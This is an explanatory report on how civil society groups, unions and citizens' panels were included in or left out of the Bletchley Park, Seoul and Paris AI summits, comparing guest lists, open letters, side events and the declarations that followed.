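# Civil society at the Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris AI summits

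## The three summits and who was invited

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments discuss artificial intelligence with companies, researchers and campaigners. The first three took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. Governments signed a non-binding declaration at each one. Everyone else came as a guest, and the hosts decided how many people to invite from outside government and business.

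The United Kingdom held the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It focused on frontier AI, which the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The organisers concentrated on the dangers of misuse, for example in a biological or cyber attack, and of losing human control over advanced systems. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration.

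South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It continued the work on safety and added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Leaders at the summit adopted the Seoul Declaration.

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: trust in AI, how to govern it globally, AI for public service, innovation and culture, and the future of work. Fifty-eight countries signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris Statement), but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

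"Civil society" means organisations that belong to neither government nor business, such as NGOs, trade unions, think tanks and campaign groups. Universities are normally a separate category, but the participant lists the UK government published for Bletchley Park and Seoul put both under one heading, "Academia and civil society", which complicates every count below.

Two sets of groups repeatedly criticised the summits. Rights and labour groups (digital rights, human rights and consumer organisations, and trade unions) mostly wanted governments to deal with the discrimination, surveillance and unfair dismissals that AI systems already cause, and to check the power of the companies behind those systems. AI safety groups worry mainly about severe risks from more advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, is a prominent example.

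The agenda at Bletchley Park suited the safety groups far better than it suited other groups. The UK government acknowledged misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation, but said that "existing international processes" and national policy were the best place to deal with them. The balance shifted at the later summits. CSIS reported a complaint that the extra topics at Seoul diluted what had made the first summit unique, and thought it had some merit. In Paris, trust in AI was one of five themes.

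Emran Mian, the British civil servant in charge of digital technologies, told MPs a week after Bletchley Park that the press had "massively oversold" the divide between civil society groups concerned with present-day risks and those concerned with existential ones. He pointed to the published guest list, which he thought favoured neither side (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

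### Bletchley Park: 46 entries under one heading

Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, explained the invitations in a thread on X. According to Tech Monitor, he planned for about 100 attendees, "roughly split" between cabinet ministers, chief executives of frontier AI companies, academics and representatives of international civil society. He attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* also quotes him as saying that this meant "very tough decisions about invitations". Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told UKTN (2023) that the lack of space was a "downside of Bletchley Park" but had brought discipline to the attendance and the agenda.

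Among companies, Clifford wanted to invite only those building the most powerful models. He denied that this would let large firms "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. He thought companies whose systems might have dangerous capabilities should face more scrutiny, while those with a narrower focus should be free to innovate.

The cap drew immediate objections. In Tech Monitor, Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, a group that writes standards for AI, warned of a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry", and the venture investor Ekaterina Almasque complained that start-ups would have no voice. Computer Weekly reported that more than 100 organisations, including trade unions, later sent Rishi Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity".

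The government also offered other ways to take part. The technology secretary held a round table with civil society groups, and four institutions ran official preparatory events: the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. All four also had places at the summit, so although the events brought more people into the discussion, the organisations in charge of it were largely the same.

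The final list, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries: 27 governments besides the host, seven multilateral organisations, 46 entries for academia and civil society, and 40 for industry. Even one person per entry would bring attendance above 100, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023) put it at approximately 150. Academia and civil society have 38 per cent of the entries, compared with the half they would have had under an even four-way split, and industry has a third.

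The table below roughly groups the 46 entries by type. Some could go in more than one row, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is both a think tank and a safety group.

| Kind | Entries at Bletchley Park | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, academies and research institutes | Alan Turing Institute; Berkman Center, Harvard; Blavatnik School of Government; British Academy; Chinese Academy of Sciences; Columbia; ETH AI Center; Institute for Advanced Study; Liverpool John Moores; Mila; National University of Cordoba; National University of Singapore; Oxford Internet Institute; Responsible AI UK; Royal Society; Stanford Cyber Policy Institute; Stanford; Université de Montréal; University College Cork; Birmingham; California, Berkeley; Oxford; Southern California; Virginia | 24 |
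| Rights and technology policy NGOs | Ada Lovelace Institute; AI Now Institute; Algorithmic Justice League; Centre for Democracy and Technology; Collective Intelligence Project; Mozilla Foundation; Partnership on AI | 7 |
| AI safety groups | Alignment Research Center; Centre for AI Safety; Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Centre for the Governance of AI; Concordia AI; Future of Life Institute | 6 |
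| General think tanks | Brookings Institution; Carnegie Endowment; RAND Corporation | 3 |
| Funders | Open Philanthropy | 1 |
| Others | Advanced Research and Invention Agency; African Commission on Human and People's Rights; Cohere for AI; Real ML; Technology Innovation Institute | 5 |

Mian was right on the narrow point. The invited groups included seven NGOs that work largely on rights and policy and six safety groups, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, has little in common with the Alignment Research Center. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, had also publicly regretted the narrow focus on frontier AI, but his institute still had a place.

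But the list contains no trade union or consumer organisation. It also does not include Amnesty International, Access Now or European Digital Rights (EDRi), all of which took a public position on the later Paris summit. The balance Mian described was among research and policy organisations.

Academic institutions make up more than half of the entries under the heading. Without the universities, academies and research institutes, and leaving aside the five entries in the last row, 17 organisations fit the ordinary meaning of civil society. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counts 34 technology companies; the other six "industry and related organisations" included trade bodies. Civil society outnumbered industry by 46 to 40 under the official headings, but on this stricter count companies outnumbered civil society by two to one.

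Several entries do not fit the heading well. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a British state research funder whose chair at the time, Clifford, helped to organise the summit. The African Commission on Human and People's Rights is an organ of the African Union. Cohere for AI was the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, which has its own entry under industry. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker, and the Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi.

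Conversely, three organisations listed under industry belong under civil society: Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour; EleutherAI, a non-profit research group; and the Omidyar Group, the philanthropic and investment network of eBay's founder. Moving them would raise the stricter count of civil society from 17 to 20, still well short of the number of companies.

The industry group was also broader than Clifford had planned. Sony, Salesforce, the data company Palantir and the defence start-up Helsing all had places, though none was then building frontier models.

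Some institutions have more than one entry. The University of Oxford appears three times, once under its own name and twice through its departments, and Stanford appears twice. Google and Google DeepMind have separate entries. At least six of the 46 entries come from the global majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Of these, only the African Commission is African and only the National University of Cordoba is Latin American.

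Being on the list may have meant an invitation to only one of the summit's two days. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the organisers meant the first day to be "broad and inclusive" and that the second "had a separate invite list". On the second day Sunak chaired a session of like-minded countries with nine AI developers, seven of which had already given safety commitments to the White House. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a parallel session for ministers at what Clifford called "country-only level". Clifford did not mention any civil society organisation at either session.

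### Seoul: nine entries against eighteen

The Seoul summit was much smaller, and CSIS called it a "mini summit". On the first day, leaders met online with a select group of AI companies, which reported on their safety measures. Ministers met in person on the second day. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) placed "key figures from industry, academia and civil society" in the ministers' session.

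The participant list, published separately in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has nine entries for academia and civil society:

- Ada Lovelace Institute
- Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank
- Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance
- Future of Life Institute
- Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that organises public testing of AI models
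- Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology
- Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal
- Seoul National University

Six of the nine had also been on the Bletchley Park list. The newcomers were Humane Intelligence and the two Korean universities. Mila may have been included because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, chaired the international report on AI safety that ministers discussed in Seoul.

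Industry has 18 entries on the same list. Between Bletchley Park and Seoul, academia and civil society lost four-fifths of its entries, while industry lost a little over half. The Technology Innovation Institute, listed under academia and civil society in 2023, seems to have been reclassified as industry in 2024, alongside companies such as SK Telecom and Tencent. Without that change, academia and civil society would have 10 entries and industry 17, still a clear majority for industry.

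By the stricter count used above for Bletchley Park, five of the nine were civil society and four were academic. The rights and safety sides remained about equal, with the Ada Lovelace Institute and Humane Intelligence on the rights side and the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI on the safety side. Again there was no trade union, nor was there a Korean NGO, and Korean civil society groups complained that the organisers had not invited them. The global majority's share rose to four of the nine entries, all Chinese or Korean.

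It is unclear how much of this drop the hosts chose. CSIS wrote that Seoul "followed the same invitation list" as Bletchley Park. That is plausible for governments, since all 20 on the Seoul list had been at the first summit, but harder to believe for civil society, because it would mean that some 40 organisations were invited and stayed away. The published lists cannot settle the question because they name only participants and don't record who declined.

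The lists show who had a chance to speak, but they are also a poor guide to influence. An organisation with one silent observer and an organisation whose director opened a round table each count as one entry. The Future of Life Institute and OpenAI both have one entry at each summit, but this doesn't mean that ministers gave them equal attention.

### Paris: a thousand guests and no list

France dropped the small format and held a summit several times the size of Bletchley Park. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* announced over a thousand representatives of the private sector and civil society, from almost 100 countries. Attendance estimates for the Grand Palais, the exhibition hall where the summit took place, vary. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, counted almost 1,000 people on the first day, while The News International's *World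 and tech leaders grapple with AI challenges at Paris summit* put the figure at around 1,500.

The grounds for an invitation were also looser. The French government described its guests as "invited on an inclusive basis in recognition of their commitment" to the action the summit promoted, a criterion that could justify almost any guest list. Clifford's rule for companies had been specific enough for an outsider to compare it with the list of companies invited.

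France appears to have published no list of participants like the two British ones, so no ratio of civil society to industry is available for Paris. The nearest official document is the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), whose signatories include some non-state bodies: the Center for Democracy and Technology, the European consumer organisation BEUC, Partnership on AI, the university Sciences Po, the French research institute Inria and the AI company Hugging Face. Their signatures indicate support for the text but do not prove that they attended the summit.

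Organisations' own accounts fill part of the gap, but it matters which day they describe, because the two days were very different. On 10 February the Grand Palais hosted an open forum of conferences and round tables for governments, businesses, researchers, artists and civil society. On 11 February heads of state and government met there in plenary session, while more than 100 other events took place around the city.

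Two organisations name the person they sent to the Grand Palais. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank on digital policy, sent its president, Samuel Le Goff, on 10 February. TEDIC, a digital rights group from Paraguay, sent its executive director, Maricarmen Sequera. TEDIC's *AI Action Summit* describes more than 1,000 people in the hall but few civil society organisations, and especially few from Latin America.

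EDRi, the European network of digital rights groups, announced that Claire Fernandez and Blue Tiyavorabun were at the summit with officials, executives, academics and "(some) civil society representatives". Christy Hoffman, general secretary of the international union federation UNI Global Union, also attended and was among the delegates quoted in the press.

The evidence places other groups in Paris, but not in the summit's official sessions. The Ada Lovelace Institute co-hosted a brunch on 12 February at which about 30 civil society experts discussed the summit. On 11 February Renaissance Numérique ran an official side event on civil society and the governance of AI with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Digihumanism, Wikimedia France, Connected by Data, The Future Society and the Avaaz Foundation. Speakers included staff from the Center for Democracy and Technology's European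 office and from SaferAI, a group that assesses how companies manage AI risks. The head of Partnership on AI spoke at another event that evening. *AI Action Summit*, a statement by the international digital rights organisation Access Now, thanks the French government for convening the meeting, but this is weaker evidence of attendance than a named delegate would be.

This reconstruction over-represents organisations that wrote about attending and misses any that came and published nothing. Even so, it shows a different mix of organisations from the British lists. Renaissance Numérique, EDRi, the Latin American rights group TEDIC and the trade union federation UNI Global Union were not listed for either Bletchley Park or Seoul.

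The French government promised "high-level guests from the private sector, civil society and international organizations" at the leaders' plenary on 11 February but did not name them. Amnesty International (2025) had already called civil society's part in the main agenda "wholly inadequate". None of the organisations above reported having a seat in the plenary session. While the leaders met, Le Goff was opening his think tank's side event elsewhere in Paris. His other invitation that day was to a gathering of companies and investors at Station F, a start-up campus.

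## Bletchley Park, 2023: the open letter, the AI Fringe and the attendees' statement

The open letter to Rishi Sunak came out on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit began. Three British organisations coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online; and Connected by Data, which wants communities to have more say over data and AI. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed.

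The unions represented by far the most people. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists Unite, Unison and the National Union of Journalists among the British signatories, alongside the American AFL-CIO (12.5 million workers), the European Trade Union Confederation (45 million) and the International Trade Union Confederation (191 million). These figures overlap, since national federations also belong to the international ones. The human rights organisations Amnesty International, Liberty, Article 19, Privacy International and Access Now also signed, as did Consumers International. Other signatories included Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies. Two individual signatories had advised the government. Tabitha Goldstaub was a former chair of its AI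 Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, had been interim chair of another advisory board until ministers disbanded it that September.

In the open letter, which the TUC published in full, the signatories called the summit a "closed door event" at which the companies building frontier AI would help to write the rules for it. They also objected that the agenda focused on "remote 'existential risks'" when AI was already harming people: employers were firing workers by algorithm, lenders were profiling applicants by postcode, and police were using discredited methods to predict crime. They argued that dealing with present harms would also "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

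They wanted the communities most exposed to these harms, and experts from many fields, to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. The letter came only two days before the summit and could hardly change the guest list, so in practice it was aimed at the later work.

AI Now and Mozilla were on that guest list themselves. This is consistent with the letter, which called civil society's involvement "selective and limited", but some of the coordinators went further. In a press release by Cantwell-Corn, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Abby Burke of Open Rights Group accused the government of having excluded people harmed by AI and "other critical expert and activist voices". Kate Bell of the TUC complained that unions and wider civil society lacked "proper representation", which was an understatement for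 unions, because none had a place. Burke's charge was too broad in the case of critical researchers, since AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League all took part.

### The government's reply

The government does not seem to have replied directly to the letter. Sunak had already given his reasons for the agenda in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. He conceded that existential risk was not something people needed "to be losing sleep over right now", but thought the consequences would be so serious that governments had to prepare. He also acknowledged that the only organisations testing the safety of AI were the ones developing it, and his solution was a £100 million government taskforce to evaluate models. He did not want to rush into legislation, and asked how ministers could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

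Byline Times (2023) asked for the guest list in October, but the technology department refused and called this "entirely normal" for such a summit.

The UK government gave its fullest defence on 31 October, the day after the letter, when it updated its account of the consultations it had held beforehand. It counted 24 events and said that ministers had attended most of them. Its partners included the four institutions that ran the official preparatory events, the entrepreneurs' network Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution. Officials held separate round tables for chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. The government said that hundreds of individuals and organisations had taken part, but its account includes no mention of trade unions.

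Many participants had raised the same concerns as the letter's signatories. They broadly accepted the government's list of frontier risks but added disinformation, bias and job losses, and some warned that badly designed regulation would favour the technology giants. Ministers therefore knew of these objections. It is less clear whether the consultations changed anything. The government said the consultations had "helped shape the conversation" but identified no change to the programme. The British Academy (2023) held its official, private round table on 12 October and hoped to feed the results into the planning. The government published the programme four days later.

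### Testing the charge of industry dominance

Academia and civil society had more entries on the guest list than industry, so the claim that industry dominated the summit needs other evidence, such as who ran the sessions, what they covered and who took part in the decisions.

According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), government representatives chaired four of the eight round tables on the first day, people from academia and civil society chaired the other four, and companies chaired none.

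| Subject of the round table | Chair |
|---|---|
| Misuse of frontier AI | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister |
| Unpredictable advances in capability | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister |
| Integration of frontier AI into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, UK technology secretary |
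| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment |
| What the scientific community should do | Angela McLean, UK government chief scientific adviser |

The published conclusions also included positions that the AI industry would be unlikely to ask for. Donelan's group called company safety policies "just the baseline" and wanted governments to set standards and regulate. McLean's group wanted the burden of proving safety to stay with the companies selling AI, and warned that power could become concentrated as it had on the internet. Teo's group considered greater restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause. Schaake's group called AI's effects on democracy, civil rights and equality an existential threat in their own right, and wanted governments to include ordinary citizens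 on their advisory boards.

The agenda gives the critics more support. Of the four round tables on risk, only Schaake's covered election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality. The UK government scheduled no session on employment or on the market power of technology companies, two of the letter's main subjects. The government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants nevertheless raised present harms on both days and wanted governments to tackle them with equal urgency. But a narrow agenda is weak evidence of corporate influence, because ministers and independent AI safety groups also wanted to focus on frontier risks.

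On the summit's second day, the participating countries and companies agreed that governments would test the next generation of models before release. Civil society representatives attended that day but were not parties to the agreement. The companies were therefore directly involved in the summit's main practical outcome, although it meant more scrutiny of their own products.

Outsiders cannot check who spoke most, because the round tables were closed to the press and the government's summaries rarely attribute a view to a particular participant. The agenda and the testing agreement show that companies had a privileged position, but not that they controlled the discussion.

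### The AI Fringe and the AI and Society Forum

People without a place at Bletchley Park could go to the AI Fringe, a series of public events from 30 October to 3 November, with the main sessions at the British Library in London. The communications consultancy Milltown Partners ran it. The organisers wanted to widen the discussion beyond frontier AI and to give a platform to communities usually left out of such debates.

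The AI Fringe had 24 partners, including Google DeepMind, Accenture and Barclays as well as Mozilla and the Institute for the Future of Work. Ten of them also had a place at the summit, including Google DeepMind, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, so the Fringe was less of a counter-summit than its name suggests. Companies helped pay for and shape many policy events of this kind, but civil society groups and the public could at least attend and speak at this one.

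Each sector wrote its own chapter of a joint report the following February. In the civil society chapter, six organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Connected by Data, argued that voluntary codes like those discussed at the summit do not reliably make companies put safety first. They wanted an Act of Parliament giving regulators the power to obtain information about AI systems and enforce their own decisions. They also wanted the new AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up to test models, to study AI products where people use them, such as in hospitals and public services.

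The industry chapter complicates the view that companies were steering attention towards distant catastrophe. Its contributors also thought that exceptional future scenarios were distracting people from AI's effects on daily life, and they asked the government to prioritise present concerns. But they had a different aim, as they hoped that addressing these concerns would build trust and encourage more people and businesses to adopt AI.

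The AI and Society Forum, held at the Wellcome Collection in London on 31 October, was closer in spirit to the open letter, and all three of the letter's coordinators spoke there. The organisers released free tickets in batches for different groups, to make room for people under-represented at the summit and the Fringe.

Two of the speeches appear in Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*. In one, Abeba Birhane, an adviser to the Mozilla Foundation, argued that talk of human extinction had no scientific basis and helped developers to evade responsibility for harm they were already doing. She cited her own audits of AI training data, in which hateful content increased with the size of the dataset, contrary to a common assumption that good and bad material would balance out in larger ones. Her finding is evidence of a present harm, but it does not show whether more advanced systems could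 also be catastrophic.

Mary Towers, a policy officer at the TUC, described employers using AI to recruit, direct and assess staff. She said workers could find such decisions hard to challenge, and the systems could push the pace of work to unsustainable levels. She wanted regulation and, above all, collective agreements between unions and employers, which the two sides could adapt to each workplace and update as the technology changed.

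### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data also tried to involve members of the public who belonged to no campaign. It organised the People's Panel on AI, a small citizens' jury that followed the Fringe and the summit for a week and then gave its verdict. The specialist firm Hopkins Van Mil ran the discussions. The Mozilla Foundation and two Cambridge-based programmes, the Accelerate Programme and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public, funded the panel.

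The Sortition Foundation, which recruits for citizens' assemblies, chose the members by lottery. Tennison and Davies explain in *Let's give people power over AI* that the foundation balanced the group by age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI, region, deprivation and whether people lived in a town or the countryside. Members included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and the owner of a tearoom.

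Sources differ on the size of the group. *People's Panel on AI* (Davies, 2023) announced 12 members before the event, and the Kavli Centre (KCESP) wrote that the lottery had selected 12. Later accounts give 11, and the organisers thanked 11 people by name at the end. The most likely explanation is that one of the 12 dropped out or never took part.

The panel met in London for four days. Members attended Fringe sessions, questioned experts, tried out AI tools and watched the summit's livestream. In a session called the Hopes and Fears Lab, they talked to scientists about AI in health, work and the arts. They discussed what they had learned every day and spent the whole of the last morning on their recommendations. That afternoon, 3 November, they presented the results to an audience that included people from Google, Mozilla and techUK. Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists seven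 recommendations:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and the global south.
2. A British system of governance in which citizens take part in decisions, with evidence from scientists, civil society and industry.
3. Public education about AI, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as the opportunities.
4. Training to help people through changes at work, possibly from a fund that employers pay into.
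5. A continuing national conversation about AI, with the People's Panel kept in being.
6. Collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency, for example through a "black box flight recorder" that investigators could open when an AI system goes wrong.

Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, reports that the members also opposed any use of AI that widened inequality or abused personal data, and did not want AI to replace judges or jurors.

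Their views spanned both sides of the argument about present and future risks. They wanted to hear more about climate change, the harm done by social media, the power of technologists, and practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. Eleven people cannot represent the whole public, and they did not agree on everything. Still, their list suggests that the choice between the two kinds of risk mattered more to organisations than to people new to the subject.

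According to the organisers, the members were mainly afraid at first and grew more hopeful as they learned what current systems could not do. ChatGPT, for example, could not answer a question about that day's weather. Connected by Data put the exercise together in six weeks. Henrietta Hopkins, who led the facilitators, had worried that this was too fast, but came to think that the speed had created momentum and that the week's intensity had helped the members trust one another.

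The people who made these judgements had a stake in the panel's success. The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation, though one of its directors sat on the panel's advisory group. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) describes a policy brief that drew on this evaluation and urged the hosts of future summits to run a similar review alongside each summit, funded by the sponsors.

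Two members of the panel opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December, and the group kept meeting online each month. But Connected by Data had committed its own time to supporting the panel only until the end of March 2024, and was looking for sponsors to continue. The organisers could publicise the recommendations, but no minister had agreed in advance to consider or answer them.

### What the invited groups said

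Some summit attendees made much the same criticisms as those outside. On 1 November, 12 signatories issued a joint statement, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT)'s *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). Seven were organisations: the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, CDT, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. The other five were individual researchers, including Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the round table on society that day, and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study.

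The open letter had mostly been about who should take part, while the communique set out what governments should do. The communique's signatories wanted regulators to enforce existing laws against harmful AI and legislators to add new ones, including compulsory independent testing, legal liability and ways for people to get redress. They pointed to medicine, cars and aircraft as industries in which safety rules had supported innovation. They also said research meant to guide policy had to be independent of industry, because companies could not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework".

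They also answered Sunak's argument that it was too early to legislate. They accepted that some questions needed more research, but said a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy and security already justified basic protections. This argument is persuasive for the AI systems then in everyday use, but it is less useful for deciding what a law on future frontier models should contain, which was the problem Sunak had raised.

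The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was the only one of the six invited AI safety groups to sign. Its support shows that a group concerned about extreme risks could also call for immediate regulation, but one signature does not show a common front. The signatories admitted that they represented "a limited few" and could not speak for all the communities that AI affects. They asked for more voices, particularly from outside the Global North.

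Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, put the argument directly to political leaders and AI executives at the smaller meeting on 2 November. Kak (2023) described herself in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* as "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". When Clifford later described that day to MPs, he mentioned only governments and companies.

Speaking about economic power, she told participants that they kept treating ever larger models as inevitable. Larger models need more chips, cloud computing and data, she said, and a handful of companies control all three. She argued that the race for scale would therefore strengthen firms that were already dominant, naming Nvidia in chips and Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing. She wanted people who represented the public to lead the discussion, since companies had a direct interest in the outcome, and hoped for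 "a very different room" in Korea and France.

Kak welcomed the move towards independent testing but called the companies' voluntary agreement fragile. She argued that until it became law, a developer would have little reason to change a product when doing so hurt its profits. She said testers needed legal protection and access to the systems, and that a bad result had to have consequences. She also asked what would happen to systems already on the market, which the agreement on future models did not cover.

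AI Now Institute's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends with Limited but Meaningful Progress* reproduces a press interview in which she was blunter, describing "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She meant that industry was setting the terms on which governments thought about AI, so even new regulation might entrench the largest firms. The first day's conclusions on regulation and concentrated power make "complete" hard to defend, though the number of civil society guests does not refute her claim.

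### Reactions to the Bletchley Declaration

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments recorded a first shared understanding of frontier AI and its risks and promised to build the scientific evidence together. They said that developers of the most capable systems had a particularly strong responsibility, and that academia and civil society also had a part in the work.

Much of the praise was for getting so many governments to agree. Carnegie Endowment president Tino Cuéllar, who had chaired a round table, welcomed China's presence and the progress on longer-term risks. Russ Shaw of London Tech Advocates, who had not attended, warned against underestimating how hard it was to bring such different countries together. Julian David of techUK was also pleased to see China and the United States in the same discussion, but said that a "showpiece every six months" would not be enough.

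Several academics were favourable too. Ciaran Martin, a professor at the University of Oxford, urged critics not to "let the perfect be the enemy of the good". A researcher quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* thought the event had beaten expectations for a first summit because it had gone beyond diplomacy to discuss human values and possible solutions. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* praised the new international framework and the deadlines that further meetings would impose. But it also said that participants disagreed politely but fundamentally about what the dangers were, and that the agreed text had not resolved this.

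One response from people concerned with extreme risks, *On the UK Summit*, declared the event a success, largely because of the safety policies that seven leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had published just before it. Outsiders could now compare the companies' policies and press the companies or governments to do better. Civil society groups at the Fringe had much less faith in voluntary measures, but the paper also treated the policies as a starting point for government action.

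Rights and labour groups had asked for something different. Amnesty International UK had wanted commitments that avoided "alarmist narratives" and moved governments towards regulation that protected human rights and gave affected communities a voice. A non-binding declaration on frontier AI could not meet those demands. The members of the People's Panel were somewhat more positive, and welcomed the Declaration's recognition that AI safety mattered. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, had some sympathy for the unions' complaint and told Computer Weekly that she would like to see unions more involved in future summits.

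## Seoul, 2024: a shorter list and the Korean groups left out

On 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened, six South Korean organisations issued a joint statement about it:

- Stop Healthcare Privatisation and Achieve Free Healthcare, a health campaign
- the Technology, Media and Culture Committee of Cultural Action
- the Digital Information Committee of Lawyers for a Democratic Society, an association known as Minbyun
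- the Institute for Digital Rights
- the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, a digital rights group
- People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy

In Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the groups supported the summit's aim of raising awareness of AI's risks and discussing how to protect people's safety and human rights. They also welcomed the Bletchley Park summit and a March 2024 United Nations resolution on AI, but thought it was time to move from abstract principles to concrete rules.

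The Korean groups objected that the official website did not properly explain how the summit would work or which stakeholders would attend, and that the organisers had "not even invited" groups critical of the Korean government's AI policy. They thought this undercut inclusion, one of the summit's themes, and warned that the public would not trust rules made through an opaque process. In the English version they wrote that the organisers had "inadvertently" undermined inclusion, but in the harsher Korean version they wrote that the organisers had damaged it from the outset.

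The participant list includes no Korean NGO, which is consistent with the complaint. By contrast, the British government mentioned in its closing announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), that civil society representatives from China attended the summit.

The six groups wanted an open forum in which all countries and many kinds of stakeholder could take part equally, instead of "an elite club of a few developed countries". The phrase "elite club" fits the leaders' session better than the ministers'. The ten countries that signed the leaders' declaration were all rich, but Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia were among the 27 that signed a ministerial statement the next day. The groups did not explain how their forum would choose its participants or reach decisions. The UN already gave every country a seat, and its March resolution was not binding.

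Neither the Korean nor the British government seems to have replied. On the day of the statement, however, the Korean presidential office explained what it meant by inclusivity. Son's (2024) *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable* described this as making the technology equitable for countries in the "Global South". The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had likewise spoken of sharing AI's benefits and respecting cultural and linguistic diversity. The six groups had already criticised this approach in their statement, arguing that developing countries and marginalised people should help to govern AI and that governments should not treat them only as beneficiaries or consumers.

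The Korean groups also urged the new National Assembly to pass a binding, enforceable AI law. The science ministry said it wanted to prevent abuses such as deepfakes, but defended the lack of penalties in its AI bill by saying that excessive regulation could hold back industry. The groups called this contradictory. They asked governments to agree on international rules as well, so that companies could not avoid national ones.

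The Assembly passed an AI law on 26 December 2024, but it did far less than the Korean groups had wanted. Byoung-il Oh, Jinbonet's president, complained in an article for APC, an international network of digital rights groups, that the law banned no uses of AI, gave affected people no rights or remedies, and exempted defence and national security. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea Faces Discussion and Concerns Regarding an ‘AI-Based Society’*, the ministry had also excluded civil society from the drafting.

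### What the Seoul Declaration promised

The signatories of the Seoul Declaration were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the full text as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the declaration's seventh paragraph, leaders affirmed the importance of "active multi-stakeholder collaboration" among governments, the private sector, academia and civil society, and promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders in conversations around AI governance".

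Computer Weekly considered this promise more explicit than the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments had only noted that inclusive action mattered. But the leaders did not define who counted as a stakeholder or decide who would choose them. They did not set a number of seats or a deadline, or commit to answering what stakeholders told them. They also promised only "conversations", which is less than a part in decisions. They introduced the promise by recognising that AI will affect "all states", so a government could claim to have kept it by consulting more countries, without inviting any NGOs.

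Ministers gave civil society a more definite task in their statement of 22 May. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. They did not mention civil society in the section on inclusivity, where they wrote about sharing benefits, teaching digital skills and involving developing countries, much as the Korean government had.

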